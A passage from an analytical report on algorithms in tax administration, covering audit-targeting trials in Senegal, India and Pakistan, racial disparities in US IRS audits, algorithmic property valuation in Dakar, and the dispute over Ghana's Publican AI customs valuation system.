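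Institutional friction is the difficulty of fitting the model into the administration's existing systems. When an inspector finds a tea stall at the address of a copper wholesaler, someone else may have to issue the cancellation order. If the case arrives outside the usual channels, it can wait behind work that has a standard form and a deadline. Recovering the tax is even harder, because a shell firm has no stock or machinery to seize and the money is with the real firms that bought its invoices. The office would have to open a separate case against each of those firms and show that the purchases never took place.

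A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a small gain. The two outcomes would also miss some benefits, such as stopping a cancelled firm from selling more invoices. The comparison was with firms that got no visit under the trial, so the study does not show whether inspectors' own choices would have done better.

### A simulated policy in Pakistan

Pakistan's tax authority chose all its audits at random in some years, which gave Lacoste and Farooq the unbiased record that Senegal and the Indian state lacked. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they use the country's income tax returns to estimate how much an audit of each taxpayer would recover immediately, how it would affect the tax that person pays in later years, and how much it would cost the authority.

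One method they compared is the causal forest, which is related to the random forest. It predicts how much an audit will change the tax a person pays, whereas an ordinary random forest would predict the amount itself. It looks for groups of taxpayers in which those who were audited later paid much more, or much less, than those who were not. When a lottery decided who was audited, researchers can attribute the difference within a group to the audit.

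The researchers then applied the resulting rule to other years, in which the authority had targeted some or all of its audits. They estimate that the actual programme lost almost 173,000 rupees (about $1,700) per audit, while audits chosen by their rule would have gained 285,000 rupees (about $2,800). By these estimates, changing only who was audited would have improved the result by 458,000 rupees per audit.

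Choosing taxpayers for the long-run effect did better than choosing them for immediate recovery, partly because an audit recovers money once, while a change in behaviour can affect revenue every year. For example, suppose a hypothetical trader pays 60,000 rupees after an audit but has learned what inspectors miss, and pays 15,000 less in each of the next five years. The state ends up 15,000 worse off. A second trader pays only 5,000 after an audit but realises that the authority can see bank records, and pays 30,000 more in each of those years, for a total gain of 155,000. A model trained on immediate recovery would select the first trader. Immediate recovery is also a weak target in Pakistan because the authority collects only about a fifth of the unpaid tax it detects.

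Best's study of random VAT audits in Pakistan casts doubt on a policy built on deterrence, because audited firms did not, on average, change their behaviour afterwards. Lacoste and Farooq use income tax returns rather than VAT data, and an average effect of about zero can hide some taxpayers who pay more after an audit and others who pay less, but neither point settles the disagreement. If income tax audits also leave later payments unchanged, the long-run part of the estimated gain disappears.

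No inspector has worked from this list, so the gain of 285,000 rupees is a prediction. It assumes that audits of the chosen taxpayers would have the same effects as random audits of similar people. That would require inspectors to put the same effort into the new cases, and inspectors in Senegal did not open all of theirs. The average gain would also fall if the authority used the rule for a much larger programme, because the rule selects the most promising taxpayers first. The large gain from better targeting in Italy is also simulated, although Battaglini and colleagues had far richer records.

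### Poor data, expertise, resistance or weak follow-up

Each study compares different things, which limits what it can say about why an algorithm fails.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Two lists, same inspectors | Audits carried out, evasion detected | The choice of firm from the effort spent on it |
| Indian state | Flagged firms with and without a trial inspection | Cancellations, tax recovered | A redundant list from a slow office |
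| Pakistan | Simulated list against the actual programme | Expected net revenue | Good targeting on paper from good targeting in practice |

Poor data is the explanation with the most direct support in Senegal. The preliminary results split the full audits by whether the tax authority held third-party data on the firm. Audits chosen by the score were 11 percentage points less likely to uncover evasion than those chosen by inspectors when the authority had no such data, and about 10 points more likely when it did. Firms that import goods or sell to the state differ from other firms in many ways, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Still, one would expect this pattern from a score that gives most weight to discrepancies.

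The records were faulty as well as sparse. The score drew partly on payroll returns, and when Senegal made large taxpayers file electronically, the new returns showed that paper filing had understated formal employment by at least 20% (Czajka, Diouf and Santoro, 2026, *Do Electronic Filing and Payment Increase Tax Compliance?*).

Easier access to the existing data did not help much. For a random subset of desk audits, the team gave inspectors either the firm's main warning signs or its data laid out in a spreadsheet. This made inspectors about 3.5 percentage points more likely to start the audit but no more likely to find anything. Poor data cannot explain the Indian result, since the data there were good enough for the model to identify firms that did not exist.

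Inspectors favoured large firms. The firms they chose in the 2019 data declared an average turnover of 463 million francs, against 290 million for those the score chose, and firms declaring less than about 16 million had virtually no chance of appearing on inspectors' lists. In the 2022 version, audits chosen by inspectors and by the score found similar evasion relative to turnover, so part of the inspectors' advantage in francs may come from choosing big firms, which any formula could do, rather than from expertise. This would be easy to test by giving turnover more weight in the score, but small firms would then escape scrutiny, and an authority might have reasons to object to that.

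Comparing the score's audits with the random ones is a cleaner test. Both carried the "New methods" label and were assigned to inspectors by lottery, so inspectors had no reason to prefer either. Among the desk audits inspectors started, those chosen by the score were 8 percentage points less likely to end in a bill or penalty than those the inspectors chose, and the random ones were 15 points less likely. The score seems to have done better than random selection and worse than the inspectors, but only 119 random audits were started, so its advantage over random selection could be luck. The inspectors' lead over both reflects what they know and also how they treat cases chosen by others.

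Tax officials may also know who should handle a case. In Senegal, inspectors carried out the desk audits they proposed, often in a trade or district they knew, while the lottery could assign cases chosen by score to anyone in the office. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) isolated this effect at Peru's environmental enforcement agency by randomly giving analysts case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists cut the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts and the algorithm did not. The experiment tested how cases were assigned, not how they were selected, so it suggests a compromise in which tax offices use a score to propose firms and a manager decides who audits them.

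Algorithms did better than officials in an experiment with Senegal's property tax. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) attribute the gap to how little the officials knew.

Resistance by inspectors could explain the unopened files. The 2024 version of the Senegal study found that firms' observable characteristics could not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the audits selected by the risk score. The most striking case was the office for lawyers, notaries and doctors, where inspectors started 18 of the 30 full audits they had proposed but only 10 of the 46 selected by the score. Those 10 led to larger initial notices than the audits inspectors had chosen themselves, though the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Inspectors may have been reluctant to confront well-connected professionals, or they may have seen that the files contained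 little information.

In full audits of firms without third-party data, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to start the score's cases than their own. Where such data existed, the gap was only one to two points. Plain hostility to the algorithm would have produced a gap in both groups, so inspectors seem to have been willing to open the score's cases when the files contained information they could use. An authority could measure resistance properly by mixing the score's cases with other inspectors' proposals, removing the labels that show how each was selected, and giving each inspector some of both.

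Weak follow-up is the main suspected problem in India, and in Pakistan it helps explain why immediate recovery is a poor target. Senegal's main result can't show whether weak follow-up mattered there, because it measures the evasion that inspectors detected, not the money that reached the treasury. The inspectors' lead over the algorithm could be smaller in money collected if large firms contest their bills more often or for longer. It could also be larger, since some of the small firms the algorithm selected may have been unable to pay at all.

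### Whether stronger models would change the result

All three studies used methods that are modest by the standards of late 2026, but a more powerful model probably would not have ranked firms much better from the same tax return data. In Senegal's simulation, replacing a hand-made formula with a random forest brought little gain. A more powerful model would still lack information that isn't in the returns, such as whether customers are queuing outside a shop.

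Recent models could do more by adding columns to the data. The Senegal team had to digitise audit results by hand. A model that reads scanned files could digitise a decade of old cases, including the inspectors' notes on why they chose a firm. It could also match a supplier's name in a state contract to a differently spelled name in the tax register. Both would add to the kind of data with which the score did well. None of these trials tested such a system, however. A model that misread a figure or merged two firms with similar names would create false discrepancies, and discrepancies weigh most heavily in the score.

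Better data can improve the list of firms to audit, but revenue also depends on how many cases inspectors open, how much evasion they detect and how much of it they collect. Suppose a list would be worth 100 million francs if every firm on it had evaded tax, and the firms that did evade account for 80% of that sum. If inspectors open half of the cases, detect 60% of the evasion in them and collect 22% of what they detect, as in Pakistan, the authority receives 5.3 million francs. A perfect model would raise this to 6.6 million, while doubling the collection rate with the original model would raise it to 10.6 million.

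## Which taxpayers are flagged wrongly or too often

An audit list can bring in more money even when most of the taxpayers it wrongly flags come from one region, trade or ethnic group. Whether this is unfair depends on which taxpayers one compares, and people who argue about a system often make different comparisons.

### Three kinds of unfairness

False-positive rates are unequal when a system flags a larger share of the honest taxpayers in one group than in another. Suppose a capital city and a northern province each have 1,000 honest traders, and the system flags 50 of them in the capital and 150 in the north. The rates are 5% and 15%, so an honest trader in the north is three times as likely to be flagged.

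Such a gap can arise even if a flag is equally reliable in both places. Suppose instead that each place has 1,000 traders, that 100 evade tax in the capital and 300 in the north, and that the system catches 80% of the evaders in both. In the capital it flags 80 evaders and 20 honest traders, and in the north 240 evaders and 60 honest traders. Precision is 80% in both places, but the system has flagged 2.2% of honest traders in the capital (20 of 900) and 8.6% in the north (60 of 700). With the same model, the authority could close this gap only by flagging more honest traders in the capital or by letting more evaders go in the north. An official may call the system even-handed because precision is equal, while a northern trader may call it biased because honest traders are flagged more often in the north, and both may have calculated correctly.

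Audit rates can also differ among equally compliant people, meaning people who underpay by the same amount, including zero. If an authority audits 2% of the coastal traders who underpay by a million francs and 6% of the inland traders who underpay by the same amount, the inland traders are three times as likely to be audited for the same offence. This comparison is hard to make because the authority knows how much people underpaid only if it has audited them, a problem known as selective labels.

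A tax office can treat owners unfairly in how much it bills them. Horizontal equity requires similar bills for similar wealth, so a tax office violates it by billing one owner 800,000 francs and the owner of an identical house next door 300,000. Vertical equity requires richer owners to pay more, and economists usually check this by comparing bills as a share of property value. Suppose a house that would rent for 2 million francs a year gets a bill of 80,000, and a villa that would rent for 20 million gets a bill of 400,000. This tax is regressive because the villa's owner pays more francs but only 2% of the annual rental value, while the house's owner pays 4%.

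### How bias enters where data are poor

In a low-capacity state, the firms that a tax authority has data on are not representative of those that owe tax. An honest importer whose goods arrive in December and sell in January can show a discrepancy between its imports and its sales for the year, while a wholesaler who deals in cash never will. Political connections can also hide a firm. If a ministry doesn't tell the tax office what it paid a favoured contractor, the office has nothing to compare with the contractor's return.

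Missing data can also count against people, depending on how a system treats a blank. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses outside records to check whether taxpayers are entitled to claim a child. Those records lacked the father's social security number more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones. The IRS believes such gaps probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency. In Senegal's score, a blank protects a firm, but a country that matched its tax register to birth or identity records could end up auditing people more often because their births were never registered.

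Past favouritism affects audit results as well as the choice of whom to audit. If an inspector took a bribe and recorded no evasion at a well-connected importer, a model trained on that file will rate similar firms as lower risk. Honest taxpayers can also be recorded as evaders. Where the law treats failure to answer a notice as agreement with it, this may happen to a trader who couldn't read the notice, and the model will then rate traders like her as higher risk.

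A model can effectively use ethnicity even when the data leaves it out. If 90% of a town's butchers belong to one minority, adding a risk point for butchers is close to adding one for the minority. A surname or a district can have the same effect. So can network analysis, if members of a community buy mainly from one another and one member's fake invoice raises the scores of the rest. Some systems use personal traits like these directly, as the Dutch tax authority did when it included nationality in a risk model. Sector is a harder case because butchers may evade more than bakers. A fair test would then compare the audit rates of butchers and bakers who underpay by the same amount.

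Small firms probably make more clerical errors than large ones, since many have no accountant. A shopkeeper who buys goods for 100 plus 18 in VAT may enter 118 as the purchase price, while her supplier correctly reports a sale of 100. A discrepancy indicator can't distinguish this error from a deliberately inflated purchase. Fraud is unlikely to explain all the mismatches between buyers and sellers in Uganda's VAT data.

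### Audit rates for Black taxpayers in the United States

The best-measured case of unequal auditing comes from a country with far better records. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name (*F*), surname (*S*) and neighbourhood (*G*):

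Pr(Black | *F*, *S*, *G*) ∝ Pr(*F* | Black) × Pr(*S* | Black) × Pr(*G* | Black) × Pr(Black)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". One calculates the same product for non-Black people and scales the two results to add up to 1. In an invented example, 12% of a population is Black. One man's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, his surname is twice as common, and the share of Black people who live in his neighbourhood is four times the share of others who do. The odds that he is Black are 12/88 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

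The formula assumes that names and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore checked the formula against about 2.5 million voter records from North Carolina, where most people had stated their race. The estimated probabilities tracked the true shares fairly well.

They then calculated audit rates in two ways. The first counts the man above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It understates the gap if, among people with the same probability of being Black, those who are Black are audited more often. The second fits a straight line to audit rates and these probabilities, and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1. It overstates the gap if people with higher probabilities are audited more often even within each racial group, for instance because distinctively Black names go with lower incomes.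 Both conditions held in North Carolina, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The lower estimate corresponds to audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Estimates for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

Elzayn and colleagues attribute around 70% of the racial gap in audit rates to the IRS auditing Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) more often than other claimants. The EITC is a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes, and it is larger for those with children. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants more often than other people. Software selected about three-quarters of the audited claimants without manual review, and race was not among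 its inputs.

To compare equally compliant people, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Black claimants had a higher estimated audit rate at every level of underpayment, including zero. Differences in evasion therefore could not explain the whole gap.

The IRS had designed its main selection programme for these claimants to find people who received too much in credits. The researchers used the random audits to simulate what would happen if the agency pursued all underpaid tax instead, while auditing the same share of claimants. Two of the simulations used a model trained to predict the amounts, and the other two used the true amounts, which no authority could know in advance.

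| Basis for selecting claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment on selected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

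Changing the target reversed the gap and nearly doubled the average underpayment on the returns the model picked. The gap reversed because different groups tend to make different kinds of mistake. Excess credits come largely from claiming a child who doesn't qualify, an error that auditors found on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. A child must live with the claimant for more than half the year, and someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child. These rules probably affect Black families more often because fewer of the parents are married. The largest underpayments come from people with substantial business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Their underpayments can be larger because there is no limit to the business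 income they can hide, while a wrongly claimed EITC was worth at most $6,143 in 2014.

The details of the real selection programme are confidential, so the evidence linking its target to the gap comes from these simulations. The link is persuasive because selecting on predicted excess credits produces almost the same audit rates as the IRS did. The prediction model itself also seems to widen the gap, which is smaller when selection uses true excess credits. Elzayn and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the available data on custody and parenthood may be less informative for Black claimants.

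An agency has a financial reason to prefer the narrower target. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, whom it can mostly audit by post. In the simulations, pursuing total underpayment would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3% to 93%. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* reports that the IRS had also lost specialised examiners faster than those who handle postal audits. An authority with a handful of trained inspectors would have an even stronger reason to choose simpler audits, since a desk audit of a shop needs much less expertise than a full audit of a mining company.

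### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Werfel, told a senior senator that the agency did not and would not consider race in choosing audits. But he acknowledged the racial disparity in audits that year and promised to change the selection process. In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model and prepared trials of two trained models, one to find people who don't qualify for credits and the other to find doubtful business expenses. It also started 53% fewer EITC audits, down from 183,607 in fiscal 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal 2024, and moved staff to other audits.

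The IRS also changed how many cases it takes from some streams of returns. It had been taking a set number, although early filers differ from late filers. It now adjusts the number as returns come in, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024).

Fewer audits shrink the gap in percentage points but may leave the ratio unchanged. If the IRS halved its audit rates of 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, Black claimants would still be audited at almost three times the rate of others. TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS had no results yet and had not defined success. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. Its research unit, which estimates taxpayers' race for this monitoring, has since reported losing 63 employees who worked at least part-time on AI, according to *Artificial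 Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Ten senators complained in January 2026 that the IRS still audited low-income EITC claimants at a higher rate than people earning $500,000 to $1 million, according to Fox Rothschild's *Group of U.S. Senators Sound Alarm About State of Federal Tax Enforcement* (2026). The comparison is by income, so it doesn't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

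### Valuing houses in Dakar

In Dakar, Senegal, replacing officials' judgement with an algorithm made the property tax fairer. The tax is 8.6% of a property's yearly rental value, with a lower rate on the first 1.5 million francs for owner-occupiers. Before the reform, officials valued only about a dozen properties a year, according to Knebelmann's *Adopting an algorithm improves tax equity when bureaucrats undervalue the wealth*, and most owners were not on the tax roll.

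Knebelmann and colleagues built their experiment into a property census that ran mainly from June 2021 to April 2023. A lottery divided 94 neighbourhoods, with 41,609 plots, into two equal groups. In one, officials asked occupants about rents and then used their own judgement. In the other, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence, and an algorithm combined them with location and built area. In outline, the formula is

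ln(value) = *a* + *b* × ln(built area) + *c* × floors + features + neighbourhood

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that *b* gives the percentage rise in value for each 1% of extra area. The researchers also tested a simpler version without the features that officials entered. It relied on location, satellite measurements and the number of floors.

Researchers set the weights using valuations of 4,916 properties by licensed assessors, whose daily fee is ten times that of the census officials. They could compare the assessors' values with the new tax roll for 2,289 properties. The algorithm that used officials' entries reduced the average error by 45% relative to officials' own judgement, and the simpler version by 56%. The simpler version had been slightly less accurate in the laboratory, but it did better in the field because officials misrecorded features, especially the type of cladding.

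| Method | Tax rate, cheapest fifth | Tax rate, most expensive fifth | Spread of tax rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the law intends | 4.4% | 8.6% | – |
| Officials' judgement | 3.8% | 1.7% | 143% |
| Algorithm with officials' entries | 6.7% | 5.2% | 60% |
| Simpler algorithm | 5.4% | 6.6% | 46% |

The spread measures horizontal inequity as the average distance from the median tax rate, expressed as a percentage of that rate. When officials used their own judgement, an owner's bill depended heavily on which official visited. Differences between officials explained 34% of the variation in the errors, compared with 9% when the algorithm used the data they entered.

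The results for vertical equity are more mixed. Officials taxed expensive homes at less than half the rate of cheap ones, and the simpler algorithm reversed this pattern. But it overvalued the cheapest fifth of homes by about a quarter, while officials undervalued them by 17%. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that a government worried about overtaxing poor owners could have officials value the cheapest fifth and use the algorithm for the rest. The algorithm would still have to predict which homes belong in the cheapest fifth, and it would miss 17% of them.

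The assessors' values both trained the algorithm and served as the standard for judging it, which could have favoured it in the comparison with officials. The main results held when the researchers tested it on properties not used in training. They also trained weaker versions on values reported by owners and tenants. These versions still came closer to the assessors' values than officials did, though some of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

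Officials undervalued expensive homes mainly because they didn't know what such homes were worth. When shown a photograph of one, with nothing to gain from a low answer, they put its rent at 31% of the true value on average. Their own rents were typically among the lowest in the city, and a fact sheet about property values did not improve their guesses. For the most expensive fifth of homes, the typical valuation was 31% of the true value when the official had met the owner and 20% when they had not. Bribery would be expected to lead to lower valuations after a meeting, so this is good evidence against it as the main cause, though some bribes may have gone unnoticed.

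Officials were also biased, valuing the same house 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired rather than employed. Retirement suggests vulnerability in Senegal, but retired owners in the survey were no poorer than others. Of the officials surveyed, 42% disagreed that it was fair for a retired owner to pay the tax. Officials saw the lower values as kindness, but a retired owner and an employed neighbour with equal houses would have paid different bills.

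Taxpayers showed little hostility to the algorithm. About half of the owners surveyed preferred it for the region, and 44.5% preferred it for their own home. Support was highest among owners of expensive homes, who stood to lose the most, and lowest among owners of cheap homes, which the algorithm tends to overvalue. In a test with hypothetical bills, halving the amount raised willingness to pay by 10 percentage points, while naming the algorithm as the method made no significant difference. Naming it raised willingness by about 3 points when the interviewer first explained, in somewhat favourable terms, that the algorithm gives similar houses similar bills.

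The simpler algorithm raised the tax assessed by 68% but the amount paid by only 15%, and only about a quarter of owners paid. The study's figure for total assessments under the simpler algorithm fell from 19.7 billion francs in an earlier version to 13.8 billion in the April 2026 version, so the size of the gain is less certain than the fact that there was one.

### Why houses were easier than audits

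The Senegalese tax administration took part in both experiments, but algorithms were better than officials at valuing houses and worse at choosing audits. This is partly because the researchers could pay an assessor for a good valuation of any house, so they could choose a representative sample and fit the formula to it. A restaurant's true profits cannot be obtained this way, so the designers of the audit score had to set its weights by judgement.

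A house is also hard to disguise, because location and size explain most of its value and a satellite can measure both without the owner's help. But the audit score depends largely on returns filed by the same taxpayers it is used to check, so a firm that learns which profit margin looks suspicious can report a different one the next year.

The census workers were temporary staff with four days of training, and many had never dealt with expensive property. Knebelmann and colleagues contrast them with the highly skilled inspectors who chose the audits. The simpler property algorithm also produced a value whether or not officials agreed with it, while a high audit score had no effect until an inspector opened the file.

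The two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered most, but it was probably the lack of true answers. A trial could test this by fitting an audit score to a large random sample of audits and giving inspectors the resulting list unlabelled. For now, the property result is a better guide to other tasks with visible, checkable answers, such as estimating a hotel's built area, than to finding hidden income.

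### Ethnic groups and political opponents in poorer countries

The audit trials in Senegal, India and Pakistan measured evasion, cancelled registrations and revenue. They did not measure audit rates by ethnicity, religion or region, so their findings on accuracy do not rule out a gap like the one estimated in the United States.

The American method would be difficult to copy because it needs tables showing how common each name is in each group, along with detailed census data on neighbourhoods. Taxpayers may not answer if asked directly. In Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*, Daniel Ho, one of Elzayn's co-authors, says that response rates have plummeted at some agencies that made questions about race voluntary. Where ethnicity and party politics overlap, a file of taxpayers' probable ethnicity would also be dangerous in the wrong hands.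 Audit rates by district and trade are a cruder measure, but an authority can calculate them from records it already has.

Deliberate targeting is a different danger, because someone intends the disparity. The two recent cases here are American, and neither has been shown to involve an audit chosen for political reasons. Hussein (2026) reports in *Democrats urge IRS watchdog to find out why a top lawyer* that Senate Democrats asked a watchdog in July 2026 to investigate why a senior IRS lawyer had left after raising concerns about influence over taxpayer audits and clashing with the White House. According to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026), the New York Times reported in November that the Trump administration's crackdown on left-wing groups included at least four IRS criminal investigations. These were not audits, and the memo pages the newspaper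 saw did not name the targets.

A published formula makes it harder to single out one opponent, because an official who adds a name has to depart from the ranking. But whoever controls the formula can target a whole group without naming anyone. Adding points for foreign donations, for example, would look neutral but would raise the scores of human rights organisations and independent newspapers.

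Political protection is harder to detect than harassment because the firms that benefit have no reason to complain. In Senegal's audit trial, a committee could remove firms from the list that a risk score had selected for audit. A committee with that power could also remove a firm owned by a minister's brother.

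## When software issues the tax bill or blocks the taxpayer

An inspector can still clear a firm that was put on an audit list by mistake, and if nobody opens the file, the firm owes nothing. But with an automated assessment, the software has already issued the bill, so the taxpayer owes the money if nobody acts.

Automated assessment also shifts the burden of proof to the taxpayer. Suppose customs suspects that a trader paid more for a cargo than the invoice shows. An inspector who wants to raise the bill has to find evidence, such as a second invoice or a bank transfer. If software raises the bill first, the trader has to show that there was no second payment, and is unlikely to have records that prove it.

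Waiting also becomes expensive when software blocks the taxpayer. A firm can keep trading during an audit, but an importer pays storage for every day a shipment is held at the port, and a firm that can't issue valid VAT invoices loses customers who want to deduct the tax. Some taxpayers will pay a wrong bill because contesting it costs more, and the authority will count the money as revenue.

### What Ghana's Publican AI compares

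Ghana charges import duty as a percentage of a shipment's value, so an importer can save money by declaring a low price. An official at the customs laboratory told MyJoyOnline that doctored invoices were a major reason for introducing new valuation software. The software, Publican AI, works alongside the platform where importers file their declarations.

Publican AI draws on invoices, packing lists, shipping documents, bank transfers and past customs records, according to officials quoted in *GRA says Publican AI boosting revenue mobilisation, trade compliance* (Nunoo, 2026). It uses these to assess the value, origin and classification of goods. Classification means assigning each product a code from an international list, and a wrong code can lead to a wrong value.

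Anthony Sarpong, who heads the Ghana Revenue Authority, told MyJoyOnline in April 2026 that the software checks declared prices against the lowest and highest prices at which a commodity has sold. In a hypothetical case where rice has sold for between $400 and $600 a tonne, the software would accept a declared price of $450 and flag one of $350.

Publican AI flagged 24.7% of declarations as too low in about its first two weeks of live use, the deputy finance minister said in Graphic Online's *Customs AI rakes in millions a day*. This figure doesn't show how many of the flags were right. The share is also surprisingly large if the lower limit really is the lowest price on record, because about a quarter of declared values would then be below any known sale price.

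One explanation is that false declarations are very common. Daniel Twimasie, who did doctoral fieldwork on import valuation, writes in Graphic Online's *Customs valuation, publican AI, future of Ghanaian industry* that customs staff estimated that a very high share of commercial declarations were inaccurate. Another is that the software sometimes compares goods that aren't alike, such as broken rice and long-grain rice. Both may be true, and only checking a random sample of flagged shipments could show how much each contributes.

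News reports give different start dates because the authority introduced the system in stages, beginning with a trial at the port of Tema in February 2026. The system went live on 11 March, according to the deputy finance minister, and became compulsory for all imports the next day. Sarpong has since dated "full implementation" to April, the first whole month of compulsory use.

### A value that officers can raise but not lower

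The directive of 12 March bars customs officers from completing an assessment at a value below the one the software generates, according to GhanaWeb's *GRA orders mandatory use of Publican AI system for all import clearances* (2026). An officer's own figure applies if it is equal or higher. Officers who don't use the system as their main basis for decisions risk disciplinary action.

Suppose an importer declares goods worth 100,000 cedis, the software values them at 150,000, and import taxes come to 40% of the value. The bill rises from 40,000 to 60,000 cedis. If an officer examines the papers and believes the invoice, the officer still can't restore the lower value. But an officer who thinks the goods are worth 180,000 can raise the bill to 72,000. Officers can therefore correct the software's mistakes only when those mistakes favour the importer.

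In April, Sarpong gave a different account. He said that Publican AI "does not determine values", that officers make the final decision, and that an importer who negotiated a good price can prove it to "the appropriate body". The two accounts are compatible only if that body is above the officer. Under the directive, importers had to take appeals against the system's decisions to a central secretariat. Officers at the port could not hear them, so they could not accept a value lower than the software's.

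That is hard to reconcile with World Trade Organization rules, which Ghana follows. Customs should normally accept the transaction value, the price actually paid. If it has grounds to reject that price, it must try other valuation methods in a fixed order, starting with the prices of identical and similar goods. Even the last method must not use minimum values, as Daily Guide's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) At Ghana’s Ports* points out. The Ghana Revenue Authority has said that its older benchmark prices are a risk-management tool and don't replace transaction values.

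There is a reasonable case for limiting officers' power, because an officer who can accept a low price can take a bribe to do so. The deputy finance minister said that a committee now settles disputes because a single officer might collude with the importer. But the directive removes only part of the opportunity for bribery, since an officer can still threaten to value a shipment above the software's figure unless the importer pays.

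The committee met twice a week. An importer whose goods the system flagged on a Monday therefore waited until Thursday, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026). If storage and container hire cost 4,000 cedis a day, the three-day wait costs 12,000. The importer in the example above is disputing 20,000 cedis of tax, so a 60% chance of winning is worth 12,000 on average. Since this only covers the cost of waiting, the importer would gain nothing on average by appealing, despite probably being right.

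Smaller firms are likely to accept a disputed valuation sooner. Twimasie argues that large importers have the resources and relationships to contest one, while small importers are less able to cope with the delay.

### The supplier and the secret price

The Parliament of Ghana's *Request For Approval Of Publican Digital Inspection Solution Agreement* (2025) names Truedare Investment Limited as the other party to the contract. According to Class FM's *TAGG President criticises Parliament over Truedare port digitalisation contract*, the company is registered in Cyprus, and Parliament was reportedly told that the system would bring no extra cost to the state. In April 2026, however, Sarpong confirmed that the government was paying for it (MyJoyOnline, 2026). He defended the procurement as highly transparent because Parliament had approved the selection, but he would not disclose the price, citing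 contractual confidentiality.

A traders' group had already requested the contract under Ghana's right to information law. The authority refused, citing a third party's confidential commercial interests, and the group asked the High Court on 5 March to review the refusal. After a hearing on 26 March, the court gave the authority until 18 April to file its defence, according to The Law Platform (2026).

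The only public figures on what Ghana might pay Truedare come from a critic, former member of parliament Joseph Cudjoe. He first estimated about 2.8 billion cedis a year under a 20% revenue share. He later put the payment at 3.28 to 3.95 billion under a 13% share, according to MyJoyOnline. The first estimate implies about 14 billion cedis of revenue and the second 25 to 30 billion, and outsiders can't check these revenue assumptions.

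The form of payment matters as much as the amount. If Truedare receives a share of revenue, it earns more whenever the software raises a declared value, even when the importer's price was genuine. A flat fee would remove that incentive. The authority could clarify how Truedare is paid by publishing the payment formula, even if it kept the technical parts of the contract confidential.

### The demand for suspension

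*Publican AI may distort import values, increase costs* (Narh, 2026) reported on 9 April that the Ghana Institute of Freight Forwarders, whose members clear goods for importers, had warned that the system could raise import duties arbitrarily. Importers and clearing agents also complained that the system sometimes went down and left goods stuck for days. The government replied that Publican AI gives results in real time, and blamed delays on importers who had entered wrong product codes.

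Trade groups called a stoppage for 13 to 17 April. On 16 April they met the deputy finance minister and Sarpong, and asked them to suspend the system, restore the earlier appeals process, disclose how the software works and set clear terms for a joint committee. The government agreed to restore the earlier process and to expand the appeals committee from six to twelve members, according to Adom Online's *Traders suspend industrial action after meeting over Publican AI system* (2026). That report gives a 24-hour limit for each appeal, while Adom Online's *Publican AI* gives 48 hours.

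The government refused to suspend the system. It offered to let the traders' leaders review it, but would not fully disclose the contracts and companies behind it, according to GhanaWeb (2026). The groups called off their action without dropping the demand, and freight forwarders were still pressing for suspension in late June, as News Ghana's *Ports Pledge Reform Again as AI Duty Anger Persists* reported.

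Not all businesses object to the system. After a demonstration, the president of the Association of Ghana Industries, whose members are mostly manufacturers, told Graphic Online that they supported it. Manufacturers have a reason to like it, since rivals who import finished goods on false invoices can undercut them. But manufacturers also import materials, so their support suggests that they didn't expect the software to overvalue those by much.

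Faster appeals would address the complaint about delay but leave the minimum value in place. The authority could make a narrower change than suspension by letting an officer accept a price below the software's if a second officer agreed and both gave written reasons. It could then count how often officers overrule the software, and for which goods. Two officers could still collude, but there would be a record of their decision and the reasons they gave.

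### How much of the extra revenue came from the software

The revenue authority credits the system with about $100 million more a month. In September, Sarpong said customs revenue had risen from an average of $350 million a month to more than $450 million (Graphic Online, *AI boosts customs revenue by $100m monthly*, 2026). MyJoyOnline (2026) reports his figures in cedis, including 5.5 billion for June. The finance minister's estimate of the increase, reported in July, was much lower (Kwansah, *AI-powered customs reforms boost monthly revenue by 17%*, 2026).

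| Source of the claim | Monthly revenue before | Monthly revenue after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis in *African Arguments*, June | 2.4 billion cedis | 3.6 billion cedis | 50% |
| Finance minister, July | – | – | About 17% |
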